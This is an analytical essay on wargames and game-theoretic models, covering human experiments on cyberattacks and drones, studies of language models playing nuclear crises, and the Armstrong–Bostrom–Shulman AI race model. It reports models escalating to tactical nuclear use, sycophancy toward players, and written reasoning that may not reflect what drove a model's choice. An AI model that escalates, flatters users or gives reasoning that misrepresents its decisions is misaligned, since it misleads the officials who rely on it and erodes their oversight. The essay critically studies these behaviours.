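The article calls the games "prescient, and also futile". But an official who believed in bombing could reply that North Vietnam held out in the game because the Americans playing its leaders, Levine's ersatz people, thought it would. Their guess turned out to be right, but in 1964 an official who doubted it needed evidence about North Vietnam, which another game with the same players would not have provided.

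Millennium Challenge 2002 was a $250 million exercise that combined computer simulation with live forces. Bartels (2016), in *Getting the Most Out of Your Wargame*, calls it a "famously failed wargame". Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, a state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans couldn't intercept them, and struck first with missiles and small boats. In the simulation, the attack sank much of the American fleet, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what Van Riper could do, and the American side won. He gave up his command in protest. The military nevertheless reported that the exercise had supported its new concepts of war.

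The restart was defensible, since thousands of troops were waiting to carry out the live parts. The mistake was treating the second half as a test of the concepts when the enemy could no longer make its best moves. The first half revealed a possible weakness that the navy could investigate, but not how often such an attack would succeed. The invasion of Iraq the following year did not show this either, because Iraq fought no comparable battle at sea.

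### Remembered hits and forgotten misses

If a defence ministry runs 200 games, and each has a 5% chance of resembling later events by luck, about ten will seem to have predicted them. If historians write about only those ten, readers can't distinguish this ministry from one with real foresight. Nimitz's praise and the Sigma games have this weakness as evidence, because people retell them for how well the games matched later events. Hardly anyone writes about a game that depicted a war that never happened. Millennium Challenge is a famous failure, but it is famous because of the dispute over its rules.

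The way people count successful predictions adds to the problem. Dougherty, in *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*, observes that pandemic games held before COVID-19 often "eerily predicted" events and the obstacles that governments then faced, yet did not guide the response. The designer of a pandemic game chooses to start it with a pandemic, so a real pandemic does not count as a successful prediction by the players. The obstacles are better evidence, but only if they came from the players' decisions and not from the script.

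Nimitz's remark that officers had played the war in many different ways also shows a limit of wargames. Games prepare officers better as they cover more possibilities, and an officer who has played a war in a hundred ways will seldom meet something wholly new. But nobody could have used those hundred games to predict which version would happen, because a prediction has to rule some possibilities out.

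Researchers would need a list of all the games in a programme, with results recorded before the events, to measure its track record. The Hoover Institution at Stanford is building an open archive of wargames, which would help if it includes the dull and mistaken ones. Hoover says that wargames do not predict the future and that their value lies in explaining why players reached a given outcome.

### Four purposes, four designs

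A game can also disappoint because its designer built something other than what its sponsor wanted. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise a 2020 review by Ellie Bartels, the wargaming researcher who wrote about Millennium Challenge. The review sorts policy games by four purposes, each of which calls for a different design.

| Purpose | What the sponsor wants to learn | A suitable design | An example about AI |
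|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a system | How experts think a problem works and how it may develop | Loose rules, experts from several fields, and time to find out why they disagree | Who would notice first that a company had automated its research? |
| Comparing conditions | Whether a change in the situation changes people's decisions | Several games that are identical apart from that change | Does the chance to inspect a rival's data centres make sabotage less common? |
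| Finding new options | Moves that depart from current policy | Players with unusual backgrounds and freedom to try anything | What could a small country do if it controlled one essential chip supplier? |
| Evaluating actions | Whether players' actions meet a standard | Fixed rules, criteria set in advance, and an opponent free to do its worst | Can a company's security team contain the theft of a model within a day? |

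Millennium Challenge went wrong partly because the organisers wanted to evaluate their concepts but took away the opponent's freedom to act. Intelligence Rising allows open-ended policy actions, so no two of its sessions differ in only one respect. This makes it better suited to exploring a system or finding new options than to comparing conditions.

Even a designer with a single purpose has to trade off analytical usefulness, realism and player engagement. *Wargames as Data* (2023) calls this the wargame designer's trilemma. A twenty-page briefing on the economy, the army and the president's rivals may feel real, but it gives players many possible reasons for what they do. Cutting it to one page makes it easier to tell which fact mattered, but may remove one that would have changed a real decision.

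### Cyberattacks in a nuclear crisis

Some researchers pursue the second purpose, comparing conditions, through controlled experiments. They write two or more versions of a game that differ in one feature, randomly assign teams to them, and compare what the teams do.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran such a game for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), with 580 players in 115 teams, in places including the Naval War College, Argentina and Thailand. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirs up a revolt in a disputed region and claims the territory. In the second, the neighbour invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 kinds of action.

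The researchers varied whether teams had an exploit and whether they had a vulnerability. An exploit was a way of hacking into the neighbour's nuclear command system that would probably stop the neighbour from launching. A vulnerability meant that the neighbour had the same kind of access to the team's system. Many experts had predicted that a vulnerable state would be tempted to use its weapons before it lost control of them.

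| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, about nine teams did, judging from the percentages, and all of them had an exploit. If exploits made no difference, each of these teams would have had an even chance of holding one, and the chance that all nine did would be 0.5^9, or about 0.2%. The result for nuclear alerts is much weaker, because with roughly 57 teams in each group, a gap of 11 or 12 percentage points would appear by chance about one time in five.

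Many players said that the vulnerability, by contrast, made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, since they doubted that the weapons would work. But some teams tried to get around the vulnerability in ways that make an accidental launch more likely. They automated the decision to launch or delegated it to junior commanders, and one team told its commanders to retaliate for a successful hack of the command system as well as for a nuclear attack.

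Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is more dangerous than fear, but their experiment supports the part about fear better than the part about overconfidence. Teams read on their information sheets that the exploit had a high probability of success, so those that trusted it were believing what the designers had told them. The experiment did not test whether real governments overestimate their exploits. The researchers acknowledge that a real exploit would rarely be so powerful. They chose an extreme case so that, if it had no effect, they could rule out effects from weaker exploits.

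Designers can't fully control what players notice, even in an experiment. Many teams built their goals around a port in the disputed region. The researchers had mentioned it only in the background booklets and were surprised that it mattered.

### Drones and crewed aircraft

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) had far fewer players, 28 in seven teams, but all had military experience. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that the aircraft was a drone, and the other three read that it was a plane whose crew of four had died.

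All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, while none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3%. Lin-Greenberg regards the sample as too small for statistics and instead bases his argument on what the players said, along with a survey experiment on military officers.

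Those discussions partly support his explanation. Two of the three teams that lost a crew wanted to punish Katunia, while none of the drone teams did. He had also expected teams that lost a crew to worry more about looking weak. But five of the seven teams raised that worry, so at least two of them had lost only a drone.

Lin-Greenberg opens with two real events that fit his result. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. Two incidents prove little, especially when the researcher chose them for the contrast, but the leaders who decided on those responses faced real consequences.

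The experiment began after the shootdown, so it cannot show whether replacing planes with drones makes war less likely. That also depends on how often shootdowns happen, and Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports Lin-Greenberg's further argument that leaders send drones into danger more readily. If drones led to three times as many shootdowns, each half as likely to escalate, the number of escalations would rise by 50%.

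### What random assignment secures

Random assignment places hawkish, tired or unusually expert players in each version of the game by chance, so their traits cannot systematically bias the comparison. An ordinary series of games cannot rule out that bias, however carefully it is run. If the results differ between versions by more than chance would plausibly produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the feature they varied. That supports a behaviour claim about these players in this game.

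The nuclear game does not show that real leaders would act like the players, who faced no real consequences for launching a nuclear weapon. If the low stakes made players more aggressive by the same amount in every version, each percentage is too high but the differences between versions are right. If real leaders would never launch in any version, their launch rate would be zero in all of them and there would be no difference to find. So the 21% in the exploit-only condition is not an estimate of how often governments with exploits would start a nuclear war, and even the direction of the effect needs support from outside the game. Nationality may also matter, since 71% of the players were American. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) raises the question of how Chinese or Russian officers would respond to losing an aircraft.

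Both experiments also left out the opponent. The teams responded to a scripted crisis and nobody adjudicated their plans, which kept every team's situation comparable. The experiments weren't games by Schelling's definition, because the misunderstandings he valued need a second group of people. Like Schelling, Compton and colleagues think the main value of a wargame is what people do when the unexpected happens. They also think anyone looking for quantitative rigour has misunderstood the method. Murphy argues that wargames can test hypotheses as well as suggest them. The two experiments support Murphy, but they tested hypotheses by giving up much of what Compton and colleagues want from a game.

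### An experiment on inspections

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* urges governments to fund experimental wargames on how AI influences people who make nuclear decisions. In the simple game model of the six-month question, a state that is falling behind chooses sabotage if it cannot inspect its rival and a bargain if it can. Experimental wargames could address part of that question by testing whether people make the same choices.

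Each team would act as the cabinet of a state whose rival is six months from a decisive lead in AI. The rival offers to slow down and share the benefits. In one version, the state can send inspectors into the rival's data centres. In the other, it can't, because the technology for inspections isn't ready. The briefing should give that reason rather than a refusal by the rival, because a refusal would also make the rival look dishonest, and the experiment would then vary two things at once. The outcome would be whether the team's written plan includes sabotage, as judged by readers who don't know which version the team played.

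The number of teams depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. If a share *p*₁ of teams choose sabotage without inspections and *p*₂ with them, the number needed for each version is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 95% level. With five players per team, this works out as follows:

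| Sabotage without inspections | Sabotage with inspections | Teams per version | Total players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 17 | 170 |
| 50% | 25% | 55 | 550 |
| 50% | 40% | 385 | 3,850 |

An experiment roughly as large as the nuclear one could therefore detect the effect of inspections if they halved the rate of sabotage, but it would probably miss a fall from 50% to 40%, which might still matter a great deal to a government. An experiment with seven teams of officers could show only an all-or-nothing effect.

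Having a live team play the rival would bring back the bluffing and misreading that Schelling wanted. But each pair of teams would give only one observation of the state that is behind, so the design in the middle row would need 1,100 people instead of 550, and adjudicators would have to rule consistently across 110 games.

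## Games played by language models: evidence about models or about states?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could play all 110 games of the inspections experiment without anyone recruiting players. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, write that models can finish hundreds of runs in hours, while human games take months to reach dozens. Human games are also expensive. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of a typical analytical wargame at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars.

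Games played by language models are cheap to run, so researchers can collect large samples, but it is unclear whose behaviour those samples describe. If a model playing a president orders a nuclear strike, a reader could conclude that this model orders strikes when given this prompt, that a future AI adviser would recommend one, or that a real president would order one.

### How a game runs

The researcher writes a prompt for each player that describes its state, its leader, the crisis and the moves available. The model reads the prompt and a record of earlier turns, then writes its move. A set of rules, a person or another model determines the outcome, which goes into the record for the next turn.

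Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) review 100 studies of AI in wargames in *Shall We Play a Game?* and sort the games by how much freedom the players and the adjudicator have. In some games, the players pick from a menu and a formula settles the outcome. In others, including most tabletop exercises, the players can propose anything and the adjudicator improvises. They warn that the risks grow when AI both plays and adjudicates, because there is less human oversight.

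In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, choosing actions from a menu under fixed rules. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one and told only that player about the change.

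### What the models did

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play invented nations, with ten runs per model in each of three scenarios. Their policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), reports that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and that some games ended in nuclear use. The worst escalation came from the only model that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Such a model mostly continues whatever text it is given, and nobody is likely to choose it as an adviser.

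Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, in *Human vs. Machine*, added the human comparison that Rivera's study lacked. They had 107 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then had models simulate the teams' responses. According to the abstract on the Hoover Institution's site, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts'. Payne adds that the models were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

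Payne's own games produced the most widely reported numbers. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts, posturing or demonstrations | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

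Accounts of the study use 95% for two different things. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats, while Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, apply it to games in which at least one side used a tactical weapon. Both can be right. Each model took 14 of the 42 seats in the 21 games, so the percentages in the table mean that 32 of the 42 players, or 76%, used tactical weapons. If both sides used them in 12 games and one side did in another eight, they were used in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%.

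The Live Science headline *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* is defensible if "strikes" means tactical ones. All-out war occurred in only three games, and a model deliberately chose it in only one of them. But the models never chose any of the eight conciliatory options available, even when they were losing.

### What the designers put in

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Testing it only in the open-ended scenarios would have made it look like a cautious model. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

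Some of the models' reasoning came straight from their briefings. Power transition theory holds that a state may fight before the balance of power shifts against it. In every game built around such a shift, models talked about a closing window of opportunity, and Payne counts this as support for the theory. But in one of the quotations, Claude was repeating what the designer had told it: "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". The prompts also described one leader as unpredictable, and models playing that leader wrote about using their reputation for unpredictability.

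The accident rule contributed too, because its accidents could only make an action more aggressive. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. Even a small chance per move can produce such a figure, since a 5% chance would give a game with two players and 16 turns an 81% chance (1 − 0.95^32) of at least one accident. The Jerusalem Post nevertheless linked the 86% to the models' "aggressive impulses". Two of the three all-out wars happened when the rule raised an already severe choice by GPT-5.2 to the maximum.

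*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) avoids this kind of mistake. In its game, two models fight on a small grid to destroy each other's base. A rush to nuclear weapons dominated the 54 matches, and typically only one side launched. Ricci attributes this pattern, which could look like a failure of deterrence, largely to his own rule that both sides launch secretly and at the same time.

**Does escalation come from the model or from the game?** League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had language models play three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first, the models set their own goals and avoided war, but carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war. In the third, Red was instructed to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

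League and Dawson suggest that the assigned goal may cause the escalation. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot rule out other explanations. Their models could also write any move, while Payne's chose from a menu. Panda and Reddie instead attribute the escalation to the text that models learn from. Books on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it.

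*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game at George Mason University that produced the opposite behaviour. Fifteen defence attachés and other military representatives from NATO countries faced ChatGPT, which played Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, ChatGPT sent armed coastguard vessels, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged media footage of the boarding. But it kept the pressure below the level of open conflict and never threatened to use nuclear weapons. Outside experts on Russia thought its behaviour was too logical and measured for the Kremlin.

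The prompt included a penalty for escalation, which Wolfe thinks rewarded caution. She also suggests that models trained on a broad range of text tend towards reasonable, consensus-style answers. Panda and Reddie, by contrast, use the training text to explain why models escalate. Both explanations could be right for different models and prompts, but since the training text can be used to explain either result, researchers need to test its effect separately.

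League and Dawson propose testing one version of one model in a single scenario, varying only whether the model chooses from a menu of actions and whether it is given a goal. With 100 runs of each of the four combinations, researchers could compare 200 runs with a goal against 200 without one. If the rate of nuclear use were near 50%, they would probably detect a difference of 14 percentage points or more. Playing the same 400 games with human teams of five on each side would take 4,000 people. If nuclear use were common in all four combinations, the model or its training would be a likelier cause than the menu or the goal. If it appeared only when the model was given a goal, the results of earlier studies may be due to the instructions given to the models.

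Even small changes in wording can affect a model's decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites work in which models made different decisions after researchers reworded a crisis prompt or reran it unchanged. It also cites a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English.

### Textbook games inside AI-risk stories

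Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on much simpler games in *GT-HarmBench*. They took entries from a public list of AI risks and had GPT-5.1 turn them into short stories, each built on one of six standard games with two players and two options. In one story, based on the prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits.

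Each of 15 models played both sides of 1,535 such stories. They reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 61% of the time overall, and 47% of the time in the prisoner's dilemmas.

The study calls the other 39% failures, which is a judgement about what is good for the group. In a prisoner's dilemma, a language model that defects does what a game model predicts. If it cooperates, it may be weighing something that isn't included in the payoffs.

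The way the researchers presented the games changed the models' choices. When they added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of choices that were best for the group fell by about 11 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does. When they showed only the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemmas, models chose the equilibrium about 91% of the time.

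*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) takes a similar explanation from wargaming research, that highly abstract games encourage escalation because they hide the moral consequences of conflict. The payoff experiment supports this explanation for language models but doesn't show whether people respond in the same way.

GT-HarmBench cannot show that a real arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, because its designers chose the payoffs. GPT-5.1 matched each risk involving several actors to about three games on average, so the same risk could appear as a prisoner's dilemma in one story and as a stag hunt in another.

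Cobben and colleagues also added remedies to the prompts of six models. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side raised the share of good outcomes by 31 percentage points. But in Chicken, some remedies backfired. Models often pressed on when they read that the other side would give way, and mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26% when the models exchanged messages and to 38% with contracts. The mediator result is weak evidence about diplomacy, because the mediator was only a paragraph of text that the models had no reason to doubt. The Chicken result suggests that a promise to back down may invite the other side to push harder, which researchers could test on people.

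### A thousand runs of one model

In the prisoner's dilemmas, the models' scores ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers ran a sample of the stories five times, the standard deviation of each model's score in that game was at most 8 percentage points. Someone who tested only Claude Opus 4.5 would have concluded that AI nearly always cooperates, and repeating the test would have made them more confident.

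League and Dawson compare this to a butcher who rests a thumb on the scale. Weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong answer. Human players have biases too, but their biases differ and partly cancel out.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* runs all come from one model, and ρ is the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between models, the runs tell a researcher about as much about models in general as this many independent players:

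*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

If the correlation between runs of the same model (ρ) is 0.5, a thousand runs of one model give about as much information as two independent players. A thousand runs of each of 15 models give about as much as 30, and probably less, because the models' training text overlaps. For a question about one particular model under one particular prompt, all thousand runs count as separate observations.

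The totals a study reports can therefore be misleading. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute over Greenland and has an archive of 3,615 game files and 108,450 recorded actions. But most of the non-English games appear to be synthetic, so the paper bases its main conclusions on the English games alone. It also uses only eight models.

### From the model to an adviser or a government

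The studies give good evidence about how particular models acted under particular prompts. Payne's 21 games are enough to show that GPT-5.2 can be restrained in one scenario and use nuclear weapons in another. Anyone testing a model for military use should therefore include scenarios with deadlines, whatever caused the difference.

Predicting how a future AI adviser will behave takes more evidence than these games provide. Payne's models played leaders with the power to launch, while an adviser would advise an official who might ignore it. The adviser would also probably be a different model. The companies behind Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro withdrew them before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their tests. To predict its adviser's behavior, a government should test the version it plans to use, with the instructions and documents it will actually receive, and observe what officials do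 with the advice.

Inferring how governments would behave from how models play has the least support. Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat games played only by models as wargames, because a wargame is a way of studying human judgement. League and Dawson would widen the definition to include AI decision-makers, since people and AI may soon make such decisions together, but they agree that these games reveal much more about models than about how people would fight a war. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) says that whether models can stand in for people at all "remains an empirical question".

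Researchers could investigate that question by giving models the same randomised wargames that people have played and checking whether each change to the game shifts both groups' choices in the same direction. The human results would have to be unpublished, because published ones may be in a model's training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that it can be hard to tell whether behaviour emerged during a simulation or came from what the model already knew. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, for example, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game.

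Even a close match between models and experts would show only that models resemble the people who play wargames, because the experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study were themselves standing in for a government.

### Models in games with human players

CSIS argues for using models in wargames alongside people. Good players are busy, and Chinese or Russian players with government connections are almost impossible to recruit. Models could take those roles, and designers could write many opening scenarios instead of one that leads straight to war. Researchers could also record every prompt, which would make a game easier to repeat. One of the three authors worked at Scale AI, which serves the federal government.

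The argument about cost is sound, but the one about missing players is weaker. A model playing a Russian leader relies on what people have written about Russia and on what the designer puts in the prompt. Wolfe's experts could say whether the AI matched their idea of the Kremlin, but no Russian official was there to correct them. The AI also made factual errors, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. Still, it split the NATO players over how to answer a legal claim with no real basis. That may be useful for training an alliance to handle disagreement, even if the real Russia would act differently.

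Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever replace human players. She argues that people hold grudges, forget things and think about survival, while a model optimizes for a set goal. She adds that professional games are mainly about how players reach their decisions, and that nobody can trust a model to keep a game's secrets. Her point about survival is less persuasive, because human players know that their lives aren't at stake in a game either. Her point about process is stronger, since designers can ask human players to explain their decisions afterwards.

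A model can also give reasons, and Payne collected about 780,000 words of them. But Matlin and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. The other five dangers they list are a tendency to escalate, hidden biases, losing track of what is happening in long games, sensitivity to the prompt, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Sycophancy is a particular problem when a model plays the enemy, because the model may confirm the plan that the game was supposed to test.

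Panda and Reddie would rather have models draft scenarios, help adjudicators and sort notes after a game, leaving the decisions to people. Some seminars at the US Army War College already use models to speed up adjudication, according to War Room (2026), the college's online journal. Adjudication shapes what the players do next, so a model's rulings also need checking. Before the game, the organisers could give the model the same move 20 times in slightly different words. If a blockade succeeds in 11 of the rulings and fails in nine, the wording or chance may be deciding the outcome. Rolling a die with published odds instead would at least let the players know that the outcome depends on chance.

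## How a formal race model reaches its conclusions

A game model needs no adjudicator, because its rules specify the outcome of every combination of choices. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race to build AI, and their model is short enough to work through by hand. They wrote the paper for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre in Oxford, and many later models of AI races refer to it.

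### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety precautions *s*, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first.

The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions don't affect this risk, because only the winner's AI gets built. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

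The least obvious number is μ, the score of the strongest possible team when it takes no precautions. Full precautions always lower a team's score by one point. If μ is 1, the strongest team scores 0 with full precautions, the same as a team with no capability that takes none. If μ is 5, the strongest team loses only a fifth of its score by taking full precautions, and a careless rival will struggle to overtake it. The higher μ is, the more winning depends on capability rather than on skipping precautions.

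### Teams that know nothing

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, because organisations knew what money and people they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Suppose two teams both start with full precautions, and μ and *e* are both 1. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Taking a win from its rival is worth 1, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.01. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is twice the loss, so the team reduces its precautions.

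Its rival reasons the same way, and both keep cutting safety. Each cut makes winning less valuable, because the winner's AI is less likely to work. When both reach a safety level of 0.5, the gain from another small cut has fallen to 0.005, the same as the loss, so neither team has a reason to cut further.

In general, a small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and a win is worth *se* more than a loss. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the equilibrium:

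ε × *se*/μ = ε/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ is less than *en*, every team sets its level of precaution, *s*, at μ/(*en*), and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, or 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is larger, every team takes full precautions. When μ equals *e*, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they reduce each team's own risk from cutting safety but not the benefit. A small cut in safety still adds ε/μ to a team's chance of winning. But with five teams, each would otherwise win only one race in five, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

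Enmity instead affects the gain from cutting precautions. If *e* falls from 1 to 0.5 in the race between two teams, taking a win from the rival is worth half as much. The gain from the first cut then equals the loss, so both teams keep full precautions and the risk drops from 50% to zero.

### Teams that know their own strength, or everyone's

In the next case, each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals'. The equilibrium safety level becomes *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with μ and *e* at 1, that is *x*/2. The strongest possible team chooses 0.5, the same level it would have chosen without knowing its capability, and every weaker team chooses less. A team that knows it is weak gives up safety because it otherwise has little chance of winning. The risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

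If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the top two teams matter. Call the gap between them Δ and the leader's safety level *s*. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, which would leave its AI with less than that chance of working. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore take as many precautions as it likes until these two amounts are equal:

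*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, so *s* = Δ/*e*

A leader that is far ahead can be careful without losing the race more easily than one with a rival close behind. Extra teams make it harder for the leader to be careful, because the average gap between the top two shrinks from a third of μ with two teams to a sixth with five.

The formulas give these chances of disaster for six settings:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
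|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. *Racing to the precipice* makes a stronger claim in its abstract, that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The fourth row is a counterexample, because the race there is safer when teams know everything than when they know only their own strength. The paper acknowledges in its body that this exception arises when both μ and enmity are low.

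The last two rows show an exception to the rule about extra teams. When each team knows only its own strength and μ is high, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1%, because only weak teams gamble and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins.

### What the algebra settles

All of these results depend on the model's assumptions. Anyone who doubts the 50% figure can redo the calculation in an afternoon, and a reader can catch an overstatement, such as the one in the abstract, by putting numbers into the formulas. A player in a tabletop exercise has no comparable way to check a facilitator's ruling.

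Critics sometimes complain that such results are tautologies, true only because the assumptions already contain the conclusion. Syll, in *Game Theory*, quotes a reply that a game theorist would like nothing better than for this to be so, since the theorems of mathematics are tautologies too. The reply is a fair defense of the derivation, but it doesn't support the assumptions.

A conclusion can follow from a model's assumptions and still surprise the people who made them. Armstrong and colleagues found a way that knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous, although many people would expect openness to calm it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) examines another, in which one laboratory's safety warning also gives a competitor a hint of how far the laboratory's project has advanced. In models of ordinary arms races, where states stockpile weapons that already exist,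 better information about rivals tends instead to reduce the risk, according to *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

The algebra can't show that real developers have these payoffs or what the parameters are. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leading company is two months ahead of its closest rival, the most that the AI Futures Project's February grading allowed. Δ then depends on how long full precautions would delay the leader. If the delay is three months, Δ is about 0.67 and the chance of disaster is 33%. If it is two years, Δ is about 0.08 and the chance of disaster is 92%. Nobody knows how long full precautions would take, or even exactly what they would be.

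Armstrong and colleagues cautiously suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when capability and enmity are low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, sharing is better if μ is below about 1.7 and secrecy is better above it. An adviser who doesn't know whether μ is 1 or 3 therefore can't choose between the two policies.

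### The story that comes with the numbers

The formulas in a race model don't refer to AI. Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer (2008), in *The roles of stories in applying game theory*, point out that a table of payoffs doesn't represent any particular situation until somebody attaches a story to it. The story identifies the players, their possible actions and what the payoffs stand for. For the prisoner's dilemma, two mathematicians at RAND first devised the payoffs for an experiment, and the mathematician Albert Tucker then invented the story about prisoners.

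Modellers also work in the other direction, from a story to a table. Rousseau described hunters who need everyone's help to catch a deer, any of whom might run off after a passing hare. A well-known textbook turns this story into a game by filling in "a few details". In the game, exactly two hunters choose at the same time and care only about the meat. Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer object that some of these changes distort the situation. For example, leaving out future hunts means nobody can punish a hunter who chased the hare.

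Armstrong and colleagues make similar changes. Their race has one finish line, whereas AI companies release model after model. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and each team's capability is independent of the others', although real companies compete for the same chips and researchers. Even μ has to be explained in words, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it as the average difficulty of developing the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

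The same table can describe two quite different situations in AI. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A goes ahead | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In one story, A and B are governments, and going ahead means training a more powerful and possibly dangerous AI. If both hold back, they avoid an accident. If only one holds back, the other gains a lead but risks an accident.

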